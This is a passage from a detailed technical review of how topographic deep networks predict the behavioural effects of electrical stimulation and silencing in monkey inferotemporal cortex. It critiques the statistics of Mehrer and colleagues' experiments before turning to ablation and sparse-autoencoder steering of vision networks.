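| *r* in layout C | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

Layouts A and B get the same score, although the correlations in B are half as large. An earlier form of the loss compared *r* with *D* directly and would have penalised B. This was a problem on small sheets because, if no two units are more than 0.25 mm apart, *D* is at least 0.8 for every pair, and the network can satisfy that loss only by making nearly all its units respond alike.

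The total loss is the task loss plus 0.25 times the sum of SL over the layers. Margalit and colleagues chose this weight by comparing the resulting maps with those in macaque and human brains. With a weight of zero the networks had no organised maps, and with a high weight the maps deteriorated. Training with the spatial loss lowered object categorisation accuracy from 48.5% to 43.9%, as measured by a linear classifier applied to the network's activity.

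In the layer that best matches high-level visual cortex, units that prefer the same category gather in patches. The number and size of these patches did not differ significantly from those in brain scans of eight people, but their arrangement was less similar. The sheet had patches for ordinary objects, which the human brains lacked, and a large patch for places with face patches on either side. The spatial loss only compares units within a neighbourhood, so it has little influence on where on the sheet a patch forms.

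Patch size matters for stimulation because it determines whether a pulse stays among similarly tuned units. The rival models reproduced the brain's patches less well. A self-organising map, which arranges the features of an already trained network, had patches that were too large. The Interactive Topographic Network, which penalises long connections, had patches of about the right size but more than twice as many as the human brains. When Margalit and colleagues trained their own network to name objects, keeping the spatial weight at 0.25, it formed no category-selective patches.

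Topography makes little difference on the usual test of a brain model, in which researchers predict each recorded response from a weighted mixture of model units. Margalit and colleagues found that topographic and ordinary networks did about equally well on it, and Mehrer and colleagues found the same in one of their monkeys. The topographic network did clearly better when each small volume of a brain scan had to be matched with a single model unit. This stricter test is closer to simulating an electrode, which pairs one place on the model's sheet with one place in cortex.

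### From pulses to activity

The perturbation module is the formula that turns stimulation settings into changes in the units' activity. Mehrer and colleagues print theirs as:

Δr(d) = min(r_base + γ · f_pulse, r_max) · exp(−d / λ(I))

- Δr(d) is the change in the firing rate of a unit at distance *d* from the electrode, in spikes per second (Hz).
- r_base is the baseline firing rate, which they set to 30 Hz.
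- f_pulse is the number of pulses per second, and γ is the increase in firing rate for each extra pulse per second.
- r_max is a ceiling of 200 Hz, which prevents unrealistically high activity.
- λ(I) is the distance over which the effect falls to about 37% of its value at the electrode. It grows with the current *I*.

The paper gives no values for γ or λ, so suppose, for illustration, that γ is 0.4 and λ is 0.5 mm. At the 300 pulses per second used in the monkeys, the first part of the formula is min(30 + 120, 200) = 150 Hz. A unit 0.25 mm from the electrode changes by 150 × exp(−0.5), or about 91 Hz, and a unit 1 mm away changes by 150 × exp(−2), or about 20 Hz.

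There is a problem with the formula as printed. At a pulse rate of zero, the first part is still 30 Hz, so the unit at 0.25 mm changes by 18 Hz and the one at 1 mm by 4 Hz, although the electrode is delivering nothing. Mehrer and colleagues also write that stimulation increases activity in proportion to the pulse rate, which is true only if the baseline is subtracted:

Δr(d) = [min(r_base + γ · f_pulse, r_max) − r_base] · exp(−d / λ(I))

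With the same assumed values, this version gives 73 Hz and 16 Hz, and no change without pulses. It also agrees with the description of the modules that Mehrer and colleagues adapted. *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects* (Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) describes a module as taking the settings of an intervention and giving the resulting change in neural activity. The printed formula therefore probably contains a notation error, though the code could contain the same error.

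If it does, the model would probably still rank the sites in the same order. Every site in the monkey experiment received the same current and pulse rate, so the two versions differ by one constant factor (150 versus 120). The predicted sizes of the effects would be less reliable.

An error in λ would matter more. On a large, evenly filled sheet, the total activity a pulse adds is proportional to λ², so doubling λ quadruples it and also brings in units with other preferences. In the MT experiments, raising the current from 10 to 80 microamps removed the directional bias. A simulation could improve on tuning here, because a tuning curve recorded at the electrode's tip is the same for both currents, while a simulated pulse with a larger λ would reach the neighbouring patches. Mehrer and colleagues took the spread from earlier measurements, which they describe as coming from primate IT, but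 one of these, from 1968, concerned pyramidal tract cells in motor cortex.

The formula makes the effect depend only on distance, not on the image being shown. *Visual stimuli amplifies the effect of optogenetic stimulation in the inferotemporal cortex* gives a reason to doubt this, because monkeys are worst at detecting stimulation of IT when no image is shown. Mehrer and colleagues leave open whether a simulated pulse should add to a unit's activity or multiply it. Suppose a face unit fires at 5 Hz in response to a teapot. A pulse that adds 60 Hz raises it to 65 Hz. A pulse that triples activity also adds 60 Hz to a unit firing at the 30 Hz baseline, but it raises the face unit only to 15 Hz, which might not be enough to change the model's answer.

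Real pulses also travel along connections. The topographic network has no connections within a layer, so a simulated pulse can't spread from one patch of IT to another. In *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity*, Nejatbakhsh, Fumarola and colleagues (2024) instead inferred from spontaneous activity how neurons in a monkey's prefrontal cortex influenced one another, and used this to predict how stimulating a single site would affect the rest.

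The formula also omits the duration of stimulation, though it includes the pulse rate, so a pulse train of 200 milliseconds has the same simulated effect as one of two seconds. *Recurrent network contributions to visual response dynamics in macaque IT* describes a more detailed method, in which researchers inject simulated current into units that adapt over time and compare the units' responses with those of IT neurons excited with light.

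### From activity to a choice

The monkey experiments measure choices, so the model also needs a rule for turning IT activity into an answer. Schrimpf, Mc Grath and DiCarlo (2021), in *Deep Topographic Models Predict the Behavioral Effects of Neural Perturbations*, used a linear classifier, which gives each unit a weight for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest weighted sum. They trained it on undisturbed activity, then simulated interventions in a 10 by 10 mm sheet of model IT and recorded how the classifier's performance changed. Training it first matters because a classifier trained on disturbed activity could learn to rely on other units, whereas a monkey has little chance to relearn the task when stimulated and unstimulated trials are mixed at random.

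Mehrer and colleagues instead compare similarities, which requires no training. The network processes the sample picture and the two extremes of its sequence, and the model's choice is the extreme whose IT activity is more like the sample's. The simulated pulse acts only on the response to the sample, as in the monkey experiment, where the pulses ended 25 milliseconds before the two choice pictures appeared.

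Suppose a layer has one teapot unit and one face unit. The teapot picture produces activity (8, 2), the face picture (2, 8), and a sample nearer the teapot (6, 4). If the model chooses the picture whose activity is closest to the sample's, it chooses the teapot, which is 2.8 away, over the face, which is 5.7 away. A pulse that adds 5 to the face unit moves the sample to (6, 9). The sample is now 7.3 from the teapot and 4.1 from the face, so the model chooses the face.

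Because the network always responds the same way to the same picture and pulse, a single sequence produces a curve that is flat or has one abrupt step. Mehrer and colleagues therefore average over 30 sequences for each site. If the model chooses the face extreme in 12 of the 30 without the pulse and in 21 with it, the predicted proportion rises from 0.40 to 0.70. Differences between sequences replace the variation between a monkey's trials, but the two have different causes, so there is no reason to expect the simulated curve to be as steep as the monkey's.

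The similarity rule has no learned weights, so it cannot represent a brain that ignores some of the neurons near an electrode. A classifier can give a unit a weight of zero, but its weights are the ones that best solve the task in the model, and the monkey's brain may use others. Neither rule includes how the monkey plans eye movements, so such a model could not have predicted the bias towards one target in Verhoef and colleagues' second monkey.

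### Silencing pieces of IT

The earliest test of a topographic network against an intervention used the 25 muscimol injections that lowered monkeys' performance by an average of 0.2 d′. *Reversible Inactivation of Different Millimeter-Scale Regions of Primate IT* (Rajalingham and DiCarlo, 2019), the full account of those experiments, shows that the losses were very uneven. Each injection was one microlitre, which strongly suppresses neurons in a region about 2.5 mm across. The monkeys had to tell apart pairs drawn from five objects: a bear, an elephant, a dog, a plane and a chair.

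To find out how uneven the losses were, the researchers compared the most and least affected pairs at each site. Noise alone would make one pair look worse than another, so they used half the trials to choose the two pairs and the other half to measure them. The most affected pair lost 0.44 d′, while the least affected lost 0.06, which is not distinguishable from zero.

The losses were also larger for objects on the opposite side of the visual field from the injection (0.26) than for objects on the same side (0.17), and nearby injections impaired similar sets of object pairs. Forecasts based on recordings also worked when the intervention was silencing. The pattern of losses at a site could be predicted from how well the local neurons distinguished each pair of objects.

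Rajalingham and colleagues summarised the unevenness with a sparsity index, which is 0 if the deficit is equal for every pair and 1 if it is confined to one pair. The average index, 0.71, was significantly higher than in simulations where the drug affected all pairs equally and significantly lower than in simulations where it affected only one.

They then silenced connected patches of units in their topographic networks by setting the units to zero, passed the remaining activity to a readout trained beforehand, and measured the size and sparsity of the losses. They repeated this with patches of different sizes at many random positions, in 10 networks trained from different starting points. The topographic networks matched the monkeys only slightly better than networks with shuffled positions.

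This is a weak result for a model distinguished by the position of its units. In a shuffled layout, a patch is a random sample of the layer, so silencing it should harm all pairs about equally, while clustering should concentrate the harm on a few pairs. Perhaps the clusters in these early networks were too weak to have this effect. The comparison was also coarse, since it used two summary numbers and did not test whether silencing a particular place in cortex impaired the pairs that the model predicted for the matching place.

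### Five results from four experiments

Schrimpf and colleagues tested their 2024 model on five results from four published studies. Two results came from the stimulation experiments on sorting faces from non-faces and on judging the identity of faces, and a third came from the muscimol experiments with five objects. The other two came from a 2015 study in which monkeys judged the gender of faces while the researchers silenced parts of IT, using muscimol for one result and light for the other. To silence neurons with light, researchers first make them produce a light-sensitive protein. They can then switch the neurons off for a fraction of a second, whereas muscimol acts for hours.

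The researchers wrote a separate perturbation module for each of microstimulation, muscimol and light. They set each module's parameters from measurements of how that perturbation affects neurons, and did not fit anything to the behavioural results. The topographic model reproduced all five results, and a model with a random layout reproduced one.

The gap between the two layouts is much wider than in the 2018 test, and it is good evidence that the arrangement of units matters. But four of the five results concern faces. A network with face patches has an advantage on these because a simulated pulse or injection in a face patch affects many face units at once. With a random layout, the same intervention affects a mixture of units wherever it lands. The test therefore mostly shows that clusters of face units are needed to reproduce experiments on clusters of face neurons. It provides less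 evidence about the large parts of IT that have no such obvious specialisation.

A model passed each test if it reproduced the study's central qualitative claim, at least for effects in the half of the visual field opposite the intervention. It did not have to predict the size of an effect, or which of two face-selective sites would produce the larger one. Reasonable changes to γ or λ would alter the size of a simulated effect but probably not its direction, so the five successes do little to narrow down the values of γ and λ, which a forecast for a particular electrode depends on.

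They also leave open whether the simulation predicts better than tuning does. The main finding of the face-sorting experiment was that more selective sites produce larger biases, as one would predict from tuning. In the muscimol experiments, recordings from the local neurons predicted the pattern of losses. Tuning would therefore have predicted at least two of the five results well without any simulated sheet, and comparing the simulation with it would have been a more demanding test than comparing it with a random layout.

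There are also two reasons to be cautious about extending these successes to later experiments. The network in the 2024 tests learned to classify images, whereas the networks that Mehrer and colleagues used to choose stimulation sites learned with SimCLR. All four studies were also in print before the 2024 tests, so although the researchers fitted no parameters to behaviour, they knew the right answers when they chose a network, a readout and a criterion for a match.

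## Choosing sites in the model and stimulating them in monkeys

In the tests on published experiments, the monkeys' results were already known, but Mehrer and colleagues made their predictions first. They simulated stimulation at many sites in a topographic network, selected the sites and pictures for which it predicted the largest shifts in choices, and then stimulated those sites in two macaques. As far as they know, nobody had tested such predictions in visual cortex before. According to EPFL's *AI brings object-level vision prosthetics closer to reality* (2026), the modellers at that Swiss university worked entirely on computers, and a team in Amsterdam tested the predictions on monkeys that already had implants for other experiments.

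Using existing implants limited the choice of sites, because the electrodes in an array stay where the surgeon put them. The model therefore had to make predictions for sites that nobody had chosen for their clustering.

### Matching the electrodes to the model

Two to four days before each stimulation experiment, the monkeys looked at 4,000 computer-generated pictures without doing a task, while the electrodes recorded from the posterior part of IT. The networks processed the same pictures, so the researchers could compare the responses of every electrode and every model unit.

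The researchers had 43 networks to choose from, which shared an architecture but differed in their random starting points and training pictures. Some had been trained on extra photographs of faces. For each pairing of a network with an electrode array, the researchers predicted the electrodes' responses from weighted combinations of the units in the network's deepest layer. They fitted the weights on nine tenths of the pictures and tested them on the rest. The share of variance explained, R², ranged from 0.05 to 0.19 in monkey 2 and from −0.06 to 0.27 in monkey 1. A negative value means the network predicted worse than a constant guess. The researchers kept the pairings with the highest values.

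This step can't distinguish a good map from a bad one, because a weighted mixture can draw on units from anywhere on the sheet. An otherwise identical network trained without the spatial loss fitted monkey 1's recordings about as well as the topographic networks did. On the same array, its R² was 0.27 in February 2025 and 0.19 in June.

The researchers then placed a simulated array of 64 electrodes on the chosen network's sheet and correlated each simulated electrode's responses with those of the real electrode at the same position in the grid. They averaged the 64 correlations, repeated this with the array at other locations and orientations, and kept the placement with the highest average. Each real electrode then had a fixed counterpart in the model.

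The simulated array moves as a rigid grid, so no pair can be adjusted separately, and the average correlation can be high even when some pairs are poorly correlated. In this invented example with three electrodes, each entry is the correlation between an electrode and its partner.

| | Electrode 1 | Electrode 2 | Electrode 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placement A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
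| Placement B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Placement A is chosen even though electrode 3 has almost nothing in common with its partner, so any prediction for electrode 3 would be about the wrong part of the model. Mehrer and colleagues don't report how high the best average was or how much the match varied across the 64 pairs, so readers can't check whether a failed prediction at some site could be due to a poor match at that electrode.

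### Pictures built around each electrode

The seven-image sequences come from a method that Papale, De Luca and Roelfsema introduced in a 2024 preprint, *Deep generative networks reveal the tuning of neurons in IT*. The method uses an image generator, here StyleGAN-XL, which turns a list of 512 numbers into a realistic picture. Because the generator made the 4,000 pictures, the researchers knew the numbers behind each one and could fit a linear formula linking those numbers to the activity at the electrodes.

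To build a sequence for one electrode, the researchers take a pattern of activity across the electrodes and change only that electrode's value, by up to five standard deviations in either direction. The formula converts each altered pattern into 512 numbers, from which the generator draws a picture. Image 1 should leave the site quiet and image 7 should excite it strongly, while activity at the other electrodes stays the same. Most of the 4,000 pictures produced far smaller deviations, so the images at either end of the sequence depend on the formula still holding well outside the usual range.

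A sequence of this kind shows a site's tuning without a verbal description. A pulse excites the neurons around the electrode, and image 7 should excite them too, so tuning alone predicts that stimulation will shift choices towards image 7 at every site. The simulation can improve on this only by predicting which sites and sequences will produce a large shift.

### Simulating the experiment first

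The researchers considered only electrodes with reliable recordings. They scored each sequence by how steeply and cleanly it changed activity at its target site. For each site, they ran the 30 best sequences through the model with and without a simulated pulse. The difference between the two averaged curves was the predicted ΔAUC. In the monkeys, they then tested the pairs of site and sequence with the largest predicted shifts.

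Choosing the sites with the largest predicted effects makes sense for steering behaviour, but those predictions tend to be too high. Suppose the true effect is 0.5 at every site, and the model's errors make it predict 0 at half of them and 1.0 at the other half. A researcher who tests only the top half will find that every prediction is double the true effect, although the model is right on average. The selection also removes most of the sites where the model predicted little or no effect, and correctly predicting no effect would have been good evidence for the model.

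In the monkeys' version of the task, the sample picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen for 100 milliseconds and then the two end images, one on each side. The monkey could look at its choice 400 milliseconds later. The pulses began 75 milliseconds after the sample appeared, so they overlapped with most of the cortex's response to it. The monkeys earned juice for choosing the end image nearer to the sample, so, as in the MT experiments, they gained nothing by following the stimulation. For image 4, which was exactly in the middle, the researchers gave the reward at random on half the trials to avoid favouring either end.

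### Larger shifts where the model predicted them

In the first experiment, pairs of site and sequence with larger predicted shifts tended to produce larger shifts in the monkeys. The correlation was 0.58 in monkey 1 and 0.53 in monkey 2, so the predictions accounted for 34% and 28% of the variation. If the values are roughly normally distributed, an experimenter using predictions with a correlation of 0.55 would pick the more effective of two sites about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

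Mehrer and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in each correlation by resampling their data, which gave 95% confidence intervals of 0.20 to 0.89 for monkey 1 and 0.16 to 0.85 for monkey 2. Resampling can give intervals that are too narrow when there are few points, and the usual approximation puts both lower limits at about 0.10. They also shuffled the monkeys' results among the predictions 1,000 times, and for each monkey, fewer than 2% of the shuffles produced a relationship as strong as the real one. The two monkeys gave nearly the same correlation, which is more convincing than either result alone.

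It isn't clear how many points went into these correlations. The paper gives 13 tested sites for monkey 1, but with 13 points a correlation of 0.58 would have a p-value of about 0.04. The reported p-value of 0.024 requires about 15 points. For monkey 2, the same calculation gives about 19. The total of 34 also fits the result for both animals together (a correlation of 0.53, p = 0.0012). Each point is probably a pair of site and sequence, and the researchers probably tested some sites with more than one sequence. Two points from the same site aren't fully independent, so the true uncertainty would be a little larger.

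The model predicted the order of the shifts much better than their sizes. Its predictions range from about 0.6 to 1.4, while the monkeys' shifts range from about −0.4 to 0.4. If the horizontal axis is the image number, and so spans six units, the model predicted that stimulation would raise the share of choices for image 7 by 10 to 23 percentage points, but the monkeys' choices moved by at most about 7 points in either direction. The monkeys' average shift was not significantly different from zero.

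A correlation ignores this kind of error, since adding 1.0 to every prediction would leave it unchanged. Suppose the predictions average 1.0 and the monkeys' shifts average zero, with about the same spread. With a correlation of 0.55, the best-fitting line pairs a prediction of 1.4 with a shift of about +0.22, and a prediction of 0.6 with a shift of about −0.22. At sites with the lower prediction, the model would predict a moderate push towards image 7, but stimulation would on average push the monkeys the other way.

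Choosing sites with large predictions probably explains some of the overestimate. The perturbation formula could also explain some, because its gain and spread came from earlier measurements, not from these monkeys. Neither easily explains the negative shifts. A pulse weaker than the model assumed would give small shifts in the predicted direction. To reverse the direction, the current has to excite neurons with other preferences or produce some signal unrelated to the pictures, as it seems to have done in Verhoef and colleagues' second monkey. The current here was 50 microamps, compared with the 10 that worked in MT, so it may well have reached beyond the neurons that shaped the image sequence.

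### An average shift without the correlation

The second experiment took place four months later and only in monkey 1, because the signals from monkey 2's implants had become too poor. The researchers allowed the stimulated electrodes to be closer together so that they would have more candidate sites, but they tested fewer sites than before, 9 instead of 13. This time the monkey's choices moved towards image 7 on average (p = 0.043). The average shift was about two thirds of the standard deviation between sites (Cohen's d = 0.67).

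The p-value comes from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the shifts by size and adds up the ranks of those away from image 7. The label "(> 0)" on the researchers' plot indicates that the test was one-sided, counting only shifts towards image 7 as evidence. The p-value of 0.043 is consistent with this. With nine sites, a one-sided test gives that value if the ranks of the shifts away from image 7 add up to 8, for example if there were three such shifts, with ranks 1, 2 and 5. This calculation uses a large-sample approximation, and an exact count gives 0.049.

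A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted the direction in advance. But a two-sided test would have given a p-value between 0.09 and 0.10, and this was their second attempt to find an average shift. If stimulation had no effect, two attempts would produce at least one result below 0.05 about 10% of the time. The average shift is therefore weak evidence by itself. Many earlier experiments in which stimulation moved choices towards what a site prefers give it some support, but those experiments did not use a model.

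In this experiment, the predicted and measured shifts were no longer significantly correlated. Mehrer and colleagues don't give the figure in the conference paper, but in their earlier preprint they reported a correlation of 0.09 (p = 0.8). Each experiment succeeded on the measure that the other failed, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. In the paper's abstract, they nevertheless describe the predictions for individual sites as "strongly correlated" with behaviour. Their abstract on the conference website is more cautious and calls model-guided stimulation a promising approach.

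### Whether fading signals explain the second result

Mehrer and colleagues attribute the missing correlation mainly to the implants deteriorating. Monkey 1's recordings did become less reliable between February and June 2025, with a significant drop on 735 of its 1,024 channels. The researchers measured reliability by showing the monkey each test picture 20 times and checking how well an electrode's responses in half of the repetitions agreed with its responses in the other half.

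Poor recordings don't directly affect the measured behaviour, though, since the researchers score the monkey's eye movements, not its neural activity. Poor recordings could affect the behaviour indirectly, by leading to badly aimed image sequences or a poor match between the array and the model. The electrodes might also have become worse at delivering current. Badly aimed sequences or weaker stimulation should have reduced the average shift, yet the average shift was significant only in June.

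A poor match between array and model would make the ranking of sites unreliable without changing the average shift, so it is the most plausible way noise could have caused this result. The researchers' analysis seems to be evidence against a poor match. They fitted weighted mixtures of model units to the February recordings and tested them on the June recordings, which gave an R² of 0.186, compared with 0.182 for mixtures fitted to the June recordings. They conclude that the mapping between model and brain remained highly stable, and that one recording session could be used for months.

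That analysis isn't decisive, for two reasons. Both fits were scored on the same June recordings, so noise in those recordings lowered both scores and doesn't show up in the comparison. A fading signal could explain why the ordinary network's score fell from 0.27 in February to 0.19 in June on the same array. The analysis also concerns weighted mixtures, which can use units anywhere on the sheet, whereas the predictions for each site depended on where the researchers placed the simulated array. They don't report whether the best placement changed between the two experiments.

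The evidence of decline is also incomplete. For monkey 1, the researchers report an average over all channels, but they chose the nine stimulated electrodes for their reliable signals and don't give the reliability of those nine. For monkey 2, they cite the same graph, which contains only monkey 1's data.

Chance may explain the drop from February to June. With nine sites, June's correlation of 0.09 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.61 to 0.71, which includes the 0.58 that the same monkey showed in February. If the model predicted equally well both times, chance would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. Combining all three correlations, weighted by their numbers of points, gives about 0.48, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.70. This assumes the points are independent, which some of them may not be. On these numbers, the June result lowers the best estimate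 of how well the model ranks sites but doesn't refute the February results.

### Other sources of the correlation

A correlation of 0.48 would be useful for choosing electrodes, but it could arise from differences between the image sequences rather than from the simulated cortex. Suppose that a network's activity changes by 12 units between images 1 and 7 of one sequence, or 2 units between neighbouring images. A pulse that adds 2 units in the same direction makes each sample look like the next image, and ΔAUC is about 1. If the activity changes by only 6 units across another sequence, the same pulse shifts each sample by two images, and ΔAUC is about 2.

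The pulse and the site could be identical in the two cases. The second sequence is harder because its pictures differ less. Stimulation would probably also shift a monkey's choices more easily when the two options look alike. If so, the predicted and measured shifts would correlate even if the model had the wrong map of IT, as long as it captured reasonably well which pictures resemble each other, as ordinary vision networks also do.

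Tuning might also predict the monkeys' shifts, without any simulated pulse. In earlier experiments, more strongly tuned sites tended to produce larger effects, and the researchers had already scored every sequence by how cleanly it changed the activity at its site. Verhoef and colleagues found higher correlations between tuning and effect than the model achieved here, but they could choose where to put their electrodes, and their sites preferred opposite shapes, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. A fair comparison would use both predictors on the same sites, and Mehrer and colleagues don't report one.

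They could still make that comparison, since it requires only the recordings, the image sequences and the shifts they have already measured. The same data would allow several other tests:

- They could shuffle the positions of the model's units, or train a network without the spatial loss and place its units at random, and repeat the predictions. Their comparison with a non-topographic network covered only how well it fits recordings, and did not extend to behaviour.
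- They could put the simulated array in the wrong place on the sheet. If the predictions were just as good, the alignment would have contributed nothing.
- They could vary how far the simulated current spreads, to find out whether the result depends on one setting.

The researchers represented variation between trials with different image sequences rather than noise inside the network, so that anyone could use the data to test a future model on the same sequences.

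Other controls would require new stimulation, which is no longer possible in these two animals. The most obvious control, which Mehrer and colleagues name as a next step, is a set of randomly chosen sites and sequences. Without it, we can't tell whether choosing sites with the model produced larger shifts than choosing them at random would have. The experiments therefore provide much stronger evidence that the model's predictions correlate with the monkeys' shifts than that the model improves the choice of sites.

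Sites where the model predicts no effect are missing for the same reason. Including them would also make a correlation easier to detect, because the predictions would span a wider range than they do when every site has a large predicted effect.

Another useful control would be to stimulate a site while the monkey judges a sequence built for a different site. The researchers can't fully rule out that stimulation changed the monkey's general state, such as its attention. They consider this unlikely because stimulated and unstimulated trials were mixed at random, and because they know of no evidence that stimulating IT has such an effect. But a monkey could still react to a pulse it didn't expect, and other experiments have shown that monkeys can detect stimulation of IT. If a monkey responded to any odd sensation by choosing the stranger-looking picture, and image 7 tended to be the stranger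 one, choices would shift towards image 7 wherever the electrode was. This could produce the average shift in the second experiment. It would explain the correlation in the first experiment less easily, because the reaction would have to be stronger at the sites where the model predicted larger shifts.

### Related work in 2026

No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. EPFL describes the results as preliminary and notes that the method can bias how a monkey sees a picture but can't yet create a percept when no picture is shown. The group's next goal for vision is to stimulate with nothing on the screen. It also has funding to try the same kind of model on hearing.

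The closest parallel is a study of a blind volunteer, *Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* (2026), by Moure, Granley, Grani and colleagues. According to UC Santa Barbara's *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026), the participant was a 27-year-old man whose visual cortex held 96 electrodes that could both stimulate and record. The researchers trained a network to predict the activity that different stimulation settings would evoke, then used it to find settings that would produce a chosen pattern. The network's settings reproduced the target patterns more accurately than other approaches, and with less current.

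This network learned from the effects of real pulses in the same person's brain. Mehrer and colleagues had no recordings from their monkeys during stimulation and relied on a formula with the same spread and gain at every electrode. The network also took account of the brain's resting activity just before each pulse, whereas the formula gives the same change whatever the state of the cortex.

The volunteer reported whether he saw a spot of light and sometimes described its shape, size, brightness and colour. The activity the electrodes recorded predicted these reports better than the stimulation settings did. This result comes from one person and simple spots of light, so it may not apply to choices between complex pictures. But if the same is true in IT, much of the error in the monkey predictions could arise at the first step, between the pulse and the activity it causes.

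Recording from stimulated neurons in IT would show whether that is so. In *Perceptography of face neurons*, Shahbazi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) stimulate IT electrically through arrays of the same type and also record from the neurons they target. They use machine learning to find distortions of a picture that a monkey struggles to tell apart from the effect of stimulation. For the sites where choices moved away from image 7, a matching distortion could give an idea of what the monkey saw instead.

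## Predicting and testing interventions on a vision network's own units

When the network itself is the system being studied, researchers can often measure every unit's effect directly. A predictor is therefore useful only if it takes less compute than the experiment, or if it tests an explanation of what the unit does.

### What to put in place of a unit's activity

Every intervention changes a unit's activity *u* by some amount Δu, and the methods differ in how they set Δu. For example, the face unit from earlier usually has an activity of 5, which rises to 7 for a face. This is what each method does to it while a face is in view.

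| Intervention | New activity | Δu |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | −7 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | −2 |
| Resampled ablation (activity from a random other picture) | 4 | −3 |
| Steering by +3 | 10 | +3 |

Zero ablation is the simplest of the three ablations because it needs no other pictures. It also suits a unit that is silent on most pictures, since zero is its usual value. For the face unit, which is never near zero, it makes the largest change of the three.

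Mean ablation holds a unit at its average activity, which removes only the part that depends on the picture. *How Do VLMs Fail?* (2026), a study of networks that answer questions about images, uses a local version. It replaces the activity at an object's position with the average over all positions in the same image and layer, on the grounds that this average is a valid point among the activations the network has processed. But an average may not resemble any of the values that went into it. If a unit is at 0 for half the pictures and at 10 for the rest, its mean of 5 never occurs. Unlike an average over many images, an average over one image also carries information about that image, such as whether the scene is indoors.

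Resampled ablation always gives a unit an activity that it had for another picture, chosen at random. It can therefore add misleading evidence as well as remove the right evidence. If the random picture contains a face, a unit that responds to faces will signal a face even when the network's input is a picture of a teapot. The result also depends on which picture is chosen, so researchers have to repeat the ablation with several.

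Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, compared mean and resampled ablation on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They disturbed whole blocks, not single units. The 12 blocks pass information between patches of the image, six by attention and six by another mechanism, Mamba. The two ablations ranked the blocks almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. Resampling did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven blocks and significantly less in none. Mean ablation lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and resampling lowered it by 0.18 points more.

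The extra damage occurs because two random pictures differ from each other more than one picture differs from the average, typically by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. Among the attention blocks, accuracy fell almost linearly as the change grew relative to the activity it was added to (r = 0.97). The choice of ablation hardly affects how these blocks rank, but a forecast of the size of the loss has to specify the ablation. That forecast should also be compared with one that uses only the position and size of the change.

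A researcher steering a unit must choose how far to move its activity. A step that is a fraction of the unit's normal variation keeps the network close to its usual state but may not change any answers. A step to the top of the unit's normal range is large enough to matter and still within what the later layers have received before. A step far beyond that range has the clearest effects, but they may be weak evidence of what the unit does on ordinary pictures. The researcher must also choose whether to add a fixed amount to the activity or set it to a fixed value. Setting the face unit to 10, for example, changes its activity by 3 when a face is in view and by 5 when the unit is at its usual level.

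### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Many recent experiments on vision networks disturb learned feature directions instead of single neurons. The usual way to find these directions is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a layer's activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard form. If *x* is the list of activities at one patch of the picture, the autoencoder calculates:

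f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The list *f* gives how active each feature is, and many of its entries are exactly zero because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second line rebuilds the activity from those features as x̂. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, *d*, and the terms *b* are constants. Training reduces the sum of the squared difference between *x* and x̂ and a penalty that grows with the total activity of the features. One of these autoencoders turns the 768 activities for each patch into 24,576 features.

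The rebuilt activity is never perfect, so feeding it to the next layer would change the network's output even if nobody had touched a feature. Stevens and colleagues therefore calculate the error, x − x̂, before the intervention and add it back afterwards. The error then cancels out. If the researcher changes only feature *j*, from f_j to f_j′, the later layers receive:

x′ = x + (f_j′ − f_j) · d_j

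This is steering along the direction d_j, as defined earlier, with α equal to the change in the feature. Zero ablation sets f_j′ to 0.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how many such features can control a network's output. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to give a picture and its caption similar codes, so it can classify a picture by comparing it with a list of words. The researchers used 5,000 words. They trained autoencoders with 49,152 features per layer, of which about 300 to 700 were typically active at a patch. The average feature is therefore inactive at roughly 99% of patches, so setting it to zero is a reasonable way to ablate it.

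To steer a feature, they set it to the same high value at every patch and recorded how the probabilities of the 5,000 words changed. Their steerability score squares each word's change in probability, averages the squares over pictures, and sums the averages over all the words. If steering moves all the probability from elsewhere onto *n* words in equal shares, the score is about 1/*n*. A feature that always produces "dragon" scores close to 1, and one that spreads the probability evenly over ten words scores about 0.1. The score ignores what the words mean, so a feature that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally gets the same score as one that promotes two kinds of boat equally.

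In the last layer, Joseph and colleagues tested 12,000 features and 192 of the 768 neurons, a quarter of each. Of the features tested, 1,322 (11%) scored above 0.10, and steering about 100 of those put nearly all the probability on one word. Steering features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, while steering neurons reached about 50. Because they tested far fewer neurons, the neurons reached more words per unit tested. The autoencoder's advantage is that it supplies far more directions to try.

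Joseph and colleagues measured and described these effects without first predicting which features would be steerable or which words each one would promote. They steered to a strength of 150, beyond which nothing more changed, and they note that steering this strongly may take the activity too far from normal.

At that strength in the last layer, the result might have been easy to predict. If no further blocks follow the steered activity, a large enough push makes the feature's direction outweigh the picture's contribution. CLIP compares only the directions of its codes, so the result should depend almost entirely on d_j and the final weights. A researcher could pass d_j through those weights, compare the output with the 5,000 words and predict the winning word without showing the network any pictures. A correct prediction would confirm where the direction points, but it wouldn't show what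 the feature contributes at its ordinary strength.

### Measuring on some pictures and predicting for others

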